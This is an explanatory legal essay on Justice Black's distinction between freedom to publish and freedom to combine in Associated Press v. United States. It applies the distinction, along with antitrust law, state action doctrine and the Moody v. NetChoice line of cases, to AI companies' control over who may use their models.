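# Justice Black's distinction between freedom to publish and freedom to combine, applied to access to AI models

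## The law and the technology a reader needs first

In June 1945, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose member publishers could obstruct the admission of their local competitors. The publishers had argued that applying antitrust law to them would abridge the freedom of the press, which the First Amendment protects. Justice Hugo Black rejected this argument in one sentence of the Court's opinion, *Associated Press et al. v. United States*. The Constitution guarantees the freedom to publish, he wrote, but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

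People who lose access to an information tool today may find that sentence attractive. The companies that run AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide who may use the models, for what purposes, and how much. Their customers use the models to look things up, write, and build their own products. When such a company denies someone access, has anyone infringed that person's freedom of speech, and if so, who?

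The rule in Black's sentence, called Black's distinction from here on, is that the First Amendment protects publishing but not an agreement to keep others from publishing. The rule removes a defence but doesn't give the excluded person a right to be let in. Any such right has to come from another law, which in 1945 was the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890. An excluded user of an AI model therefore has to consider two separate bodies of law, one that restrains government and one that restrains private firms, mostly when they act together.

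### Whom the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", not "no one shall", as the Freedom Forum's lesson plan *Introduction to the state action doctrine* (2026) points out. The Supreme Court has long applied the text to the other branches of the federal government as well, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to the states. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* (2022) explains that the Amendment generally does not restrict private parties, such as companies. Lawyers call the conduct it does restrict "state action", which means conduct attributable to government at any level, including a city council.

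For years, social media users have run into this rule when suing platforms on free-speech grounds for removing their posts or accounts. Many of these suits failed before a court reached the constitutional question, often under section 230, a federal statute that gives internet companies immunity for their publishing activities. When courts did reach it, the Congressional Research Service found, they rejected the claim because the platforms were private companies operating without government involvement.

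The Supreme Court decided a closer case in 2019, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck (2019)* gives its history. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez had made a documentary critical of Manhattan Neighborhood Network, the private company that ran Manhattan's public access cable channels. The network refused to air the film and later suspended Halleck from the channels. A federal appeals court thought the network performed a traditional public function and so had to respect the First Amendment. A sharply divided Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that governments have never been the only ones to provide forums for speech, so a private company does not become a state actor merely by providing one. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought that New York could not escape the First Amendment by hiring a contractor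 to run a public forum.

Even the dissent offers little to someone a chatbot company has banned. Sotomayor's argument depended on the channels being the government's forum, which the network only administered. A model that an AI company builds with its own money and rents out did not start as a government forum, however many people come to rely on it.

One exception matters a good deal for AI. A private company can count as a state actor if it exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to government alone, if it acts as the government's agent, or if officials coerce it so strongly that the decision is no longer its own. Informal pressure of this kind is called "jawboning", and it is hard to say how much of it turns a private decision into a government decision. A company does not become a state actor just because it works in a heavily regulated industry.

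The First Amendment also gives platforms some protection for their own choices about which views to carry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). A law that compels a company to provide access may therefore conflict with that company's rights. When an AI company bans a user on its own initiative, the user does not lose a constitutional right, though they may lose something valuable.

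### Agreement and single-firm conduct under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination … or, conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Section 2 prohibits monopolisation, along with attempts and conspiracies to monopolise. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) that Section 1 applies only to concerted action, meaning an agreement between independent firms. Section 2 also covers unilateral conduct, meaning a decision one firm takes alone, but only where that conduct creates or threatens to create a monopoly.

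Suppose three companies, Arden, Bexley and Croft, sell access to AI models and have 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. A consumer magazine buys accounts from all three, tests the models every month, and prints their prices and error rates. After a bad review, Arden cancels the magazine's account.

Arden has done nothing that section 1 covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, says in its public guidance, "Any company may, on its own, refuse to do business with another firm." Suppose that Bexley reads about the dispute, looks at its own last review, and cancels too. Croft follows a week later. The magazine now has no models left to test, but the companies have not violated section 1 if each decided independently. The FTC similarly advises a purchasing manager who has heard that other companies are dropping an unreliable supplier that the manager's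 firm may drop the supplier too, provided it has not agreed with competitors to do so. Three similar decisions in a month look odd, and the magazine's lawyers would want to see any messages between the three companies, but suspicion alone does not establish an agreement.

If executives of the three companies instead meet before anyone cancels, and each promises to drop the magazine if the others will, the refusal is concerted action, even though the magazine receives the same three emails and suffers the same loss. This kind of concerted action is called a group boycott, an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with a target.

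The promise makes the difference, even though the victim never sees it, because it removes each company's freedom to decide for itself. Croft is the smallest of the three and might have gained from staying in the tests, particularly if its error rates were good. After the promise, it no longer makes that choice alone. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *American Needle*, concerted action "deprives the marketplace of independent centers of decisionmaking". The Court also gave a practical reason. Agreements are discrete events that a court can examine and forbid, whereas a rule against every unilateral act that restrains trade would have judges reviewing almost every internal business decision and would deter firms from competing hard.

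Firms cannot avoid section 1 by making a decision through a joint body. In *American Needle*, the 32 teams of the National Football League had set up a single corporation to license their logos. It granted Reebok an exclusive licence for headwear and declined to renew the licence of American Needle, an earlier licensee. The league argued that it and its teams formed a single enterprise, which could not conspire with itself. The Court held that the licensing decisions were concerted action despite the corporate form, because the teams were separately owned businesses with separate interests and were potential competitors in selling their logos. By the same reasoning, legally separate companies under one centre of control do not "agree" with each other under section 1. If Arden, Bexley and Croft formed an association that blacklisted the magazine, a court would still ask who had really made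 the decision. If Arden owned the other two outright, the court would find no agreement among them.

The Court in *American Needle* treated the existence of an agreement and its reasonableness as separate questions, so proving an agreement does not decide the case. A few kinds of agreement are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", because they almost always harm competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2024) lists price fixing and market division between competitors, along with "some horizontal boycotts" ("horizontal" describes agreements among competitors). Because the list includes only some of these boycotts, a plaintiff who proves one cannot assume that the per se rule applies.

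Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's actual harm to competition against its benefits, usually in three steps. In the invented case, the magazine would first have to show that the ban had a substantial anticompetitive effect and that the companies have market power. Their combined 90 per cent market share, and the fact that buyers can no longer compare prices and quality, would help it do so. The companies would then have to justify the ban by its benefits to competition. They might contend that the magazine's automated tests were slowing the service for paying customers. The burden would then return to the magazine, which could answer that each company might have limited the testing through its own contract terms, without a joint ban. Courts also use a "quick look", which falls between the per se rule and this full inquiry, for agreements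 suspicious enough that the plaintiff can win without detailed market analysis. The boundaries of that category remain unsettled.

A real case resembles the invented one. The FTC charged a group of California car dealers with boycotting a newspaper to stop it from telling readers how to use wholesale price information to shop for a car. The agency proved that the boycott affected price competition and had no reasonable justification. The dealers targeted a publisher to suppress information, but the case against them depended on the boycott's effect on competition over car prices.

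Antitrust law can do only so much for speech, because it requires harm to competition, and injury to the excluded party does not establish that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), modern cases generally depend on whether conduct lets firms use market power in ways that reduce consumer welfare, total welfare or innovation, and other social and political goals have little influence on the outcome. If the three companies agreed to ban a novelist whose politics they dislike, instead of the magazine, the agreement would be just as real. But no price would obviously have risen and no product would obviously have become worse, so the novelist would struggle at the first step of the rule of reason. The novelist could try to argue that the ban reduces viewpoint competition, meaning rivalry between suppliers of information over the perspectives they offer, but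 it is doubtful that a court today would accept that as the relevant harm. Because Black's sentence is about publishing and does not mention prices, it can easily lead a reader to expect more from the Sherman Act than the Act now provides.

Section 2 still applies to a company that acts alone, but it is narrow. The plaintiff must first show monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60 per cent together with substantial barriers to entry. Arden, at 40 per cent, would probably fall short. Even at 70 per cent, its size alone would be lawful. The plaintiff would also have to show exclusionary conduct, which means shutting out rivals by something other than a better product or business skill. The magazine is not Arden's rival, so cutting it off does not exclude a competitor from Arden's market. A start-up selling a coding tool that competed with Arden's own would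 have a better argument.

A competitor denied access to an AI model would not have an easy claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act. In a case against the telephone company Verizon, the U.S. Supreme Court (2004) treated liability for refusing to deal with competitors as a limited exception. In the leading precedent, a ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement with a competitor, which suggested that it was willing to give up short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. The Court placed that precedent "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 liability. The complaint against Verizon did not fit the precedent because it did not allege that Verizon had ever dealt voluntarily with its rivals. The slightly perverse result is that an AI company that sells access to a competitor and then stops is more exposed to liability than one that never sold any.

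### How an AI company controls access

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for others to download. In this report, "model access" means permission to use a model in any of these ways.

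Many businesses depend on the API. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, had built their business around AI from the beginning. Nearly all of them relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler advocate a legal ban on unjust discrimination by model providers, but the dependence they describe follows from cost, because a start-up that can rent a model has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars building one.

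A provider can restrict access in several ways that differ in how much the user loses and how visible the restriction is.

- It can refuse an answer. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and many add separate filters that check what goes in and what comes out. The user keeps the account and loses only that answer.
- It can set rate limits or slow the service down. A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, a customer may send in a minute or a day. Providers may also put some customers in a slower queue. Slowing or rationing access without ending it is called throttling. Computing power is scarce, so a provider nearly always has an innocent reason available, and a customer who suspects unfair treatment will find it hard to prove.
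- It can ban an account, usually for a breach of its terms of service.
- It can block a region, by refusing registrations, payments or internet traffic from a country. Sometimes a government's sanctions or export rules lie behind the block, and then the question of state action arises.
- It can end an API contract. This affects the customer and everyone who uses the customer's product, as when Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf in mid-2025.
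- It can offer a model only to chosen customers. Everyone else loses nothing they had, which makes this the most difficult of the six to challenge as a refusal to deal.

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, how companies restrict a customer's access matters less than whether they decided to do so together. Three companies that agree to throttle a customer have made an agreement, just as they would have if they had agreed to ban the customer.

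The supply of alternatives also matters, both to a plaintiff trying to show market power and to a user looking for another model. In December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. A few companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models, all of which are closed. The best open-weight models are some months behind, but someone whom all the leading companies refuse can still use one. Once the weights are on the user's own machine, the developer can no longer ban the account, slow the service or end the contract.

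## Associated Press v. United States (1945)

The Associated Press (AP) supplied news to more than 1,200 newspapers, which owned it jointly and shared its costs. Its dispatches came from its own reporters, foreign agencies under contract, and the member papers, each of which had to send in the news of its district. No paper could afford to cover the world alone, so any paper that wanted national and foreign news had to get it from an agency. Only two other American agencies, United Press (UP) and International News Service (INS), were comparable in scale, and both were ordinary businesses that sold to subscribers.

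### The quarrel in Chicago

Colonel Robert McCormick, who sat on AP's board, published the *Chicago Tribune*, a conservative morning paper that opposed President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and American involvement in the Second World War. Marshall Field III launched the *Chicago Sun*, which supported both, to compete with the *Tribune*. Daniel Crane recounts in a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the *Tribune* blocked the *Sun*'s efforts to join AP. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. The Associated Press* (1942), the *Sun* was the only exclusively morning paper in the country with a circulation above 25,000 that did not receive AP news.

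Joining AP over a competitor's objection was close to impossible. Many members held a "right of protest", which only a four-fifths vote of the membership could override. The journalism historian Margaret Blanchard reports in *The Associated Press Antitrust Suit* (1987) that from 1900 to 1928 AP received a hundred applications subject to this right and admitted six, none from a paper in the protesting member's own city. From 1929 to 1941 only four more publishers applied, and all four failed. Field also offered $250,000 for the morning membership of the *Herald-American*, a Hearst paper, but Hearst wanted to keep it.

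Early in 1942 the Justice Department told AP that it considered the exclusions illegal. That April the members replaced the four-fifths vote with a simple majority but still kept the *Sun* out at the same meeting. McCormick had prepared for this by applying for membership for an afternoon Chicago paper that nobody planned to start. He later explained that it seemed useful to have other Chicago members who would not waive their rights, so that nobody could act against the *Tribune* alone.

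The government sued in August with Roosevelt's personal approval. A cabinet member wrote that the president was under "tremendous obligations" to Field for money in the 1940 campaign. McCormick's paper presented the suit as the climax of a long harassment of the press. The legal case against AP did not depend on officials' motives, but a publisher who distrusted the government had some reason to distrust the suit.

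### What the members had agreed

AP's by-laws were contracts among its members, and three of their provisions worked together. AP could send its news only to members. A member could give its own "spontaneous" local news (such as a train wreck, but not a story found through the paper's own reporting) only to AP. A member could also obstruct the admission of a competitor. Members who broke the by-laws risked a $1,000 fine, suspension or expulsion.

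The first two provisions cut an outsider off from AP's news and from news supplied directly by any member paper. The trial court found that 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies had bound themselves this way. They accounted for 34.8 million of a total circulation of 42.1 million, or about 83 per cent.

The admission rules depended on whether an applicant would compete with an existing member. If a city had no AP paper in the applicant's "field" (morning, evening or Sunday), the directors could admit the applicant without payment. If a member already published in that field, the directors could do so only with that member's consent. Without it, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members, pay a large sum, and give up any exclusive right to another news service. If the member asked, the applicant also had to get that other service to supply the member on the same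 terms.

The payment was 10 per cent of all regular assessments AP had collected from members in that city and field since October 1900, and AP passed the money on to those members. The U.S. Supreme Court put the price for a new morning paper in New York at $1,432,142.73, but that figure was already out of date. The U.S. Department of Justice had listed it in its complaint, at a time when the by-laws also set a minimum payment of three times the current annual assessments. AP dropped the minimum in February 1943, and the trial court's table gives $824,333.82 for New York. The lower figure was still enough to put off most people thinking of starting a newspaper.

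AP defended the payment as the newcomer's share of the assets that older members had built up. The trial judges objected that a newcomer with no local competitor got the same share and paid nothing, and that AP had not calculated the payment from the value of the assets. The evidence showed that the payment partly compensated older members for losing an advantage over the newcomer. The complaint pointed out that exclusion also hurt AP itself, since every additional member would have brought in more local news and spread the costs further.

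### Learned Hand's balance

Three judges in New York decided the case without a trial, on facts that AP did not dispute. AP did contest the meaning of its long history of rejected applications, so the judges set that history aside and judged the by-laws as written. Judge Learned Hand (1943), in *United States v. Associated Press*, accepted that AP had no monopoly in the usual sense, since large papers had developed without its service and some publishers preferred UP's. The by-laws did not fit any established category of illegal agreement either, so Hand weighed the members' interest in enjoying what they had built against the harm to everyone else.

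Hand thought this would have been "a nice question" if AP had dealt in steel or clothes, but the fact that it dealt in news decided the matter for him. One news service cannot simply replace another, because two reporters never give the same account of an event and editors differ over which events to cover. AP had argued that readers in a city with one AP paper already received AP's news. Hand answered that a dispatch reads differently in different papers, which may run it on the front page, cut it to a paragraph or put it on an inside page. He also thought newspapers served a public interest close to the one behind the First Amendment, which assumes that people reach sound conclusions more often by hearing "a multitude of tongues" than by trusting one authority to choose for them.

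Hand also explained why majority voting did not solve the problem. Most members did not compete with any given applicant, but each knew that one of its own competitors might apply one day. A member that voted to admit another member's competitor could expect little help in keeping out its own.

### Black's reasoning

The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in June 1945. Black reached the same result as Hand by simpler reasoning, giving news no special treatment until the end of his opinion.

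Black began by noting that AP's member publishers ran their papers to make money, just like people who sell "food, steel, aluminum". They could not claim a more favourable trial procedure than other defendants. They also could not rely on the "clear and present danger" test, under which government could punish speech only if it threatened to bring about a serious evil very soon. That test protected what people said and printed, and the government was not attacking anything AP had printed.

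AP next argued that it had not achieved a complete monopoly, which Black called "wholly irrelevant". An agreement that will necessarily restrain trade can violate the Sherman Act before it has restrained anything, and Black found the restraint in the terms of the by-laws. Undisputed facts suggested its practical effect: in 26 cities the existing newspapers held contracts with AP, UP and INS, so a newcomer would have had to pay them a large sum whichever agency it chose.

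The members also argued that they had produced the news reports and could choose their associates and customers. Black agreed that an owner may generally sell or refuse to sell. But he said the Sherman Act was meant to stop independent businesses from becoming "associates" in a plan to reduce their competitors' opportunities. A newspaper that beat a local rival this way owed its success to "the collective power of an unlawful combination" rather than its own skill. The ingenuity behind a product did not excuse such a plan. Four years earlier, the Court had ruled against a guild of clothing makers that organised a boycott to stop others from copying its designs.

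Black did not condemn exclusivity as such. A reporter may contract to write for one newspaper, and two papers in different cities may agree to exchange news only with each other. Such agreements might well be reasonable on their own but unreasonable as part of a programme to hamper competition.

Justice Black writes in note 15 of the opinion that even if the members had purposes besides preventing competition, these could not justify the combination, because the Sherman Act cannot "be evaded by good motives", a phrase from an earlier case about enamelled ironware. A group therefore cannot defend an anticompetitive agreement by showing that its members meant well, though the rule of reason still allows a court to consider whether an agreement actually improves competition.

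AP argued that the government had to prove AP's reports were indispensable, and that it could not do so because other agencies sold news and some papers had managed without AP. AP added that the public lost nothing, since anyone in Chicago who wanted AP news could buy the *Tribune*. Black rejected the indispensability test because nothing in the Act or in earlier cases required it, and because almost any restraint would survive it. AP was the largest agency and the chief single source of news for American papers, so a paper without it was "more than likely" to be at a disadvantage. That disadvantage was enough once the government had shown an agreement. The availability of substitutes carries more weight in a case against a single firm under section 2, where the plaintiff has to prove monopoly power.

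Black turned to the First Amendment only after the opinion had found an antitrust violation, and that order is important. He wrote that it would be strange if concern for a free press left the government unable to protect that freedom. He reasoned that the Amendment rests on the assumption that the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that a command to the government does not protect private groups that restrict the same freedom. His distinction between freedom to publish and freedom to combine follows from this reasoning.

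In note 18, Black answered the charge that the court order interfered with editorial freedom. The U.S. Supreme Court said the order did not make AP or its members publish anything that their "reason" told them to leave out. It only forbade them, once they had decided to publish, to combine unlawfully to limit the publication for their own financial advantage. Black added that the only compulsion to print in the record came from AP's own by-laws, which required members to print some AP news. The Court returned to this note in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), when it struck down a law that made newspapers print replies.

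### Two justices who agreed for different reasons

The Court ruled five to three. Stanley Reed, William O. Douglas and Wiley Rutledge joined Black's opinion. Felix Frankfurter supplied the fifth vote but adopted only what Black said about the decree, so four of the eight participating justices fully supported the passage on the First Amendment.

Douglas wrote separately to stress the limits of the decision. He noted that a Seattle paper and a New York paper could still agree to supply local reports only to each other. The Court had not found that AP monopolised news, a question that would have required a trial. The decree barred AP from discriminating against its members' competitors but did not order it to serve every applicant. If AP stopped admitting anyone after it had undone the effects of that discrimination, "quite different problems" would arise.

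Frankfurter, like Hand, thought the by-laws were unreasonable because they restricted access to news. "Truth and understanding are not wares like peanuts or potatoes," he wrote. In his view, such a restraint harmed the public in a way that a similar restraint on groceries would not, whether or not AP had competitors. He also thought private groups could defeat the public's interest in news as surely as a censor could.

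Black's view differs from Frankfurter's more than it seems to. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Crane reads Black as treating this as an ordinary antitrust case, in which the First Amendment neither blocked enforcement nor gave it extra force. Black did write that the Amendment provided "powerful reasons" for applying the Sherman Act, which sounds more like Frankfurter. But he also compared AP's restraints with earlier ones on tiles, ironware, lumber, women's clothes and motion pictures, and found them no less severe. Crane's reading seems right on liability. If news needs no special rule, anyone excluded from an information service has to prove the same competitive harm as anyone excluded from a lumber market, and courts now require more proof of that harm than Black did.

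### The dissents

Justice Owen Roberts, joined by Chief Justice Harlan Stone, began with the example of a single reporter. A publisher who pays someone to find out what happened may surely keep the report for their own paper, and two publishers may share the reporter and agree not to pass the reports on. Roberts could not see why the same arrangement became illegal because many joined it. Outsiders could not get AP's reports, but they could still gather news themselves, because events are open to anyone who inquires. The Court itself had recognised AP's protectable interest in its reports in 1918, when it stopped INS from copying them.

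Roberts then considered each way AP might have broken the Act and found no proof of any. Nobody could name a newspaper that had closed, or failed to open, for lack of AP service. More than 600 American papers subscribed to UP and did not belong to AP. In 1942 UP, INS and their affiliates together spent about $5 million more than AP did. The trial court had found that AP did not monopolise news reports, access to sources or the means of transmission. UP and INS also sold exclusive contracts, and no one was suing them. Roberts remarked that "nothing added to nothing will not add up to something" and accused Black of mixing these separate theories so that none would have to stand alone.

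Roberts thought the only remaining basis for the decree was a duty to serve all newspapers on equal terms, like a public utility's, which Congress had never imposed. He expected every future refusal of membership to bring AP back before a judge. He warned that the decree might be "a first step in the shackling of the press", threatening its freedom "to print or to withhold". He also feared that open membership might drive out AP's competitors and leave one agency supplying the whole country.

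Hand had already answered some of this. He reasoned that differences of quantity become differences of quality in law, and that AP was well past the size at which the public acquired an interest in it. He also replied that if AP became the only agency, it would exclude nobody, and exclusion was what made a monopoly harmful. That second reply is somewhat weak, because one agency open to everybody would still leave readers with fewer versions of events, which was Hand's own concern. The admission rules are a better answer to Roberts. AP charged applicants who threatened a member's local business and admitted the rest without charge, whereas a group that only wanted to reserve its work for those who had paid for it would have charged every newcomer.

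Roberts's evidence would probably count for more today. Black condemned the by-laws on their face, without measuring their effects. Under the full rule of reason, a court would closely consider the two large competing agencies and the many papers that had prospered without AP, and the outcome would be less certain than in 1945.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting alone, was more concerned about proof. He was willing to believe that the by-laws "ought to be enjoined", but only after a trial. The precedents Black relied on involved groups that had forced outsiders to join, change their methods or stop trading, and the government had shown nothing of the kind here. Writing weeks after Germany's surrender, Murphy noted that despotic governments had used control of the press to corrupt public opinion. He wrote that the government had never before used the Sherman Act to intervene directly in the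 spread of information. He warned that if guesses about competition could support a mild decree, they could later support a drastic one, giving "the despot of tomorrow" a blueprint.

In the two dissents, Murphy wrote that press associations could claim no immunity from the Sherman Act, and Roberts wrote that he would be "the last to deny" that newspapers could violate it. All eight justices therefore accepted Black's distinction to the extent that it denied the press an exemption from the Act. They disagreed about whether AP had restrained trade unreasonably and whether an order to admit competitors itself restricted the press.

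### The decree

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a modest order in *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al* (1944). It permanently barred AP from applying its admission rules or adopting others with a similar purpose or effect. AP could still restrict membership if members had no power over the terms for admitting a competitor in the same city and field, and if the by-laws stated that AP would disregard how admitting an applicant would affect competition with members.

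The court also banned the rules that confined AP's news and its members' local news to the group, and a contract that gave AP exclusive rights to the Canadian Press agency's reports. It banned these only because of their connection with the admission rules, and it allowed AP to apply for relief once it had changed those rules. All eight justices refused the permanent ban the government wanted.

AP's members amended the by-laws on 28 November 1945. They admitted the *Sun* by 949 votes to 34, with what Time described as "considerable reluctance". The District Court's *Modification of Judgment* (1946) then lifted the bans on exclusive news sharing and on the Canadian contract. AP members could again agree to keep their news from outsiders, as long as they no longer used membership to keep out one another's competitors. McCormick still wanted Congress to exempt press associations from antitrust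 law. According to Time's *The Colonel's Caucus*, AP publishers backed the idea by 114 votes to 30 in an unofficial session after their next annual meeting, but the attempt in Congress failed.

### Two readings of Black's sentence

Black's sentence can be read narrowly, as only removing a defence to a Sherman Act claim, or broadly, as describing a separate wrong. On the broad reading, people who combine to silence others violate the freedom to publish, and those they silence have a right to be let in.

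Black wrote that "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some", and that the First Amendment does not sanction "repression of that freedom by private interests". A reader who saw only those lines could reasonably conclude that the broad reading is right, and that the Amendment protects one private party against another.

The rest of the case does not support reading the First Amendment as a ban on private repression. The government sued under the Sherman Act, and the Court found a violation of it before discussing the Constitution. Black's statement that the First Amendment does not sanction private repression means that the Amendment provides no excuse for it, but not that the Amendment forbids it. The remedy is consistent with this narrower reading, because Field's paper obtained a vote on membership under fairer rules rather than a right to AP news.

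Suppose a socialist daily had applied to AP from a town where no member published, and the directors had rejected it because they disliked its politics. On the broad reading, this is a clear case of many publishers combining to keep another from publishing. But Douglas understood the decree to reach only discrimination against members' competitors, and the daily would not have competed with any member. It would have needed to bring a new antitrust case and prove harm to competition, and Black's sentence would have helped it only if AP had raised a First Amendment defense.

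The narrow reading is therefore better, though it doesn't make the sentence trivial. In 1945 the country's leading publishers sincerely believed that the Constitution protected their arrangement, and another group of speakers that restricts others may make the same claim.

### Five questions for later cases

The AP case combined several features that need not occur together. Through the by-laws, AP's members agreed to shut out competitors and withhold a product that other papers used as raw material. The government's only role was to enforce the law, and the remedy did not control what anyone printed. When a company now refuses access to a platform, a model or information, some of these features may be missing, which weakens the comparison with AP. Five questions help determine how far the comparison holds.

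1. Was there an agreement? In 1945 nobody had to infer one, because the members had written it down and consented to it. Most later refusals leave no such document, and a decision that one firm makes alone is outside the sentence altogether.

2. Were others kept from speaking, or did the parties limit only themselves? AP's members restricted their own sales, but they did so in order to deny news to competing papers. If two newspapers agree not to print the names of crime victims, they limit themselves and leave a third free to print them. Such an agreement may still restrain trade, as when competitors agree to produce less, but it is not an agreement to keep others from publishing.

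3. Was a commercial input withheld, or the parties' own expression? AP's dispatches were somebody's writing and also the material from which other papers made their pages. Black treated them as goods in trade, while Roberts saw the "literary product" of the members' thought and research. The more a refusal resembles an editor's choice about what to say, the stronger the refuser's own First Amendment claim becomes.

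4. What part did government play? Here it sued to open a private arrangement. If officials order or press a company to close access, the First Amendment may restrain the officials, and an antitrust case against the company may miss the party that made the decision. Even in 1945, the ties between Field and the White House gave McCormick grounds for asking whose purposes the law was serving.

5. What would a remedy compel? AP had to stop letting members use its admission rules against their competitors, and every editor remained free to leave a story out. An order to print a competitor's article, or to supply every applicant on equal terms, would go beyond anything the Court approved.

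## Moody v. NetChoice and whether AI companies act as editors

The 1945 decree did not dictate what editors printed, so Black could deal with editorial freedom in a footnote. Editorial freedom is a speaker's First Amendment right to choose what to include in its own expression and leave out of it. The Supreme Court worked out the limits of this right in later cases about laws that did dictate what editors printed. AI companies now rely on those cases when a state tries to regulate their models.

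### Newspapers and cable

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' leader who was running for the Florida legislature. A 1913 state law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply for free and just as prominently. The *Herald* refused, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law.

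Supporters of the law had relied on *Associated Press*. They argued that a few owners controlled the press, that ordinary people could no longer answer back, and that Black's language about diverse sources gave publishers duties as well as protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger described this argument at length and did not seriously dispute its facts, but he objected to the remedy because a right of access would need government enforcement, which would conflict with the First Amendment. He also used the 1945 case against Tornillo. Black had written in note 18 that the decree forced nobody to print what they would rather leave out, and Burger took this as evidence that the Court had already foreseen the problem with compelled access, meaning a legal duty to carry another's speech or to supply another with a service.

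Burger gave two reasons for protecting the *Herald*. First, a paper that has to give up space for replies may avoid controversy. Second, even if printing a reply cost nothing, choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job, and the state may not take it over.

The broad reading of Black's sentence, on which an excluded speaker has a right to be let in, therefore fared badly in 1974 but somewhat better twenty years later. Congress had required cable operators to set aside some of their channels, up to a third on larger systems, for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court agreed that operators exercise editorial discretion when they choose channels, but it applied a milder test than in *Tornillo*. Under this test, called intermediate scrutiny, a law is valid if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts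 no more speech than necessary. The Court upheld the rules in 1997 by five votes to four.

The Court applied the milder test for two reasons. First, the duty to carry a station did not depend on what the station broadcast, though four justices thought that favouring local stations was itself a judgment about content. Second, a cable operator owned the wire into the home and could cut off any channel it disliked, whereas a newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop its readers from buying a magazine. Citing Black, the Court said that the First Amendment does not prevent government from stopping private interests that use physical control of a critical pathway to restrict the flow of information.

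*Turner* is probably the furthest the Court has extended Black's opinion, since the law compelled access and the case involved no agreement among the cable companies. But the decision depended on the cable operator's control of the wire into subscribers' homes. Someone refused by one AI company can usually use another company's chatbot, so an AI company looks more like a newspaper than a cable operator, at least while it has capable competitors.

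The Court has ruled both ways in other cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that it has let parade organisers exclude a group whose message they didn't want to convey, and has let a private utility keep a consumer group's material out of its newsletter. But the Court allowed a state to make a shopping centre admit students who were handing out pamphlets. A shopping centre doesn't express anything by letting people in, and its owner had no message that the students could interfere with.

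### The Florida and Texas laws

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to counter what their legislators saw as bias against conservatives on social media. Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. Among other things, it barred them from removing or demoting a news organisation's posts because of their content, and from demoting posts by or about political candidates. The Texas law covered social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and banned nearly every kind of action against a user's expression on the basis of viewpoint, from deleting a post to showing it to fewer people. Both laws also required platforms to explain removals to the affected users.

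NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws with another industry group. One federal appeals court kept most of Florida's law on hold because it considered content moderation an editorial judgment. Another ruled for Texas, reasoning that moderation is "not speech" and that, even if it were, the state could act to protect a diversity of ideas.

A Supreme Court dissent quoted Black before that second ruling. In May 2022 the appeals court let the Texas law take effect while it considered the case, and the platforms asked the Supreme Court to block it. The Court did so by five votes to four, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts in *A close look at Justice Alito’s dissent*. Justice Samuel Alito (2022), joined by two colleagues, dissented in *NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton*. He set out Texas's argument that a ban on viewpoint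 discrimination might be a permissible way to prevent what Black had called "repression of [the freedom of speech] by private interests".

Alito was describing the state's argument, and he added that he had no "definitive view" on the questions it raised. Still, three justices took the argument seriously. It was stronger in one respect than the argument a banned user might make from the same words, because Texas had passed a statute it could rely on and the user would have none. Congress had likewise passed the Sherman Act before the government sued AP.

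The rest of the comparison is wrong. The quoted words come from the sentence immediately after Black's distinction, and the private repression he had in mind was by a combination of publishers. The Texas law applied to decisions each platform made separately, without an agreement among platforms. It also regulated each platform's own feed, whereas AP's by-laws had withheld a raw material, news, from other papers. The 1945 decree left every editor free to omit a story, but Texas wanted platforms to carry posts they had decided to remove.

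### What the Court decided in 2024

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions without finally ruling on either law. NetChoice had challenged the laws "on their face", meaning as a whole, and such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked at little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out how the laws might affect direct messages, Gmail's filters, Etsy's customer reviews or Uber.

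All nine justices agreed to send the cases back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion also corrected the court that had sided with Texas. Four justices joined the whole opinion, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the part that drew general principles from *Tornillo*, *Turner* and the parade case.

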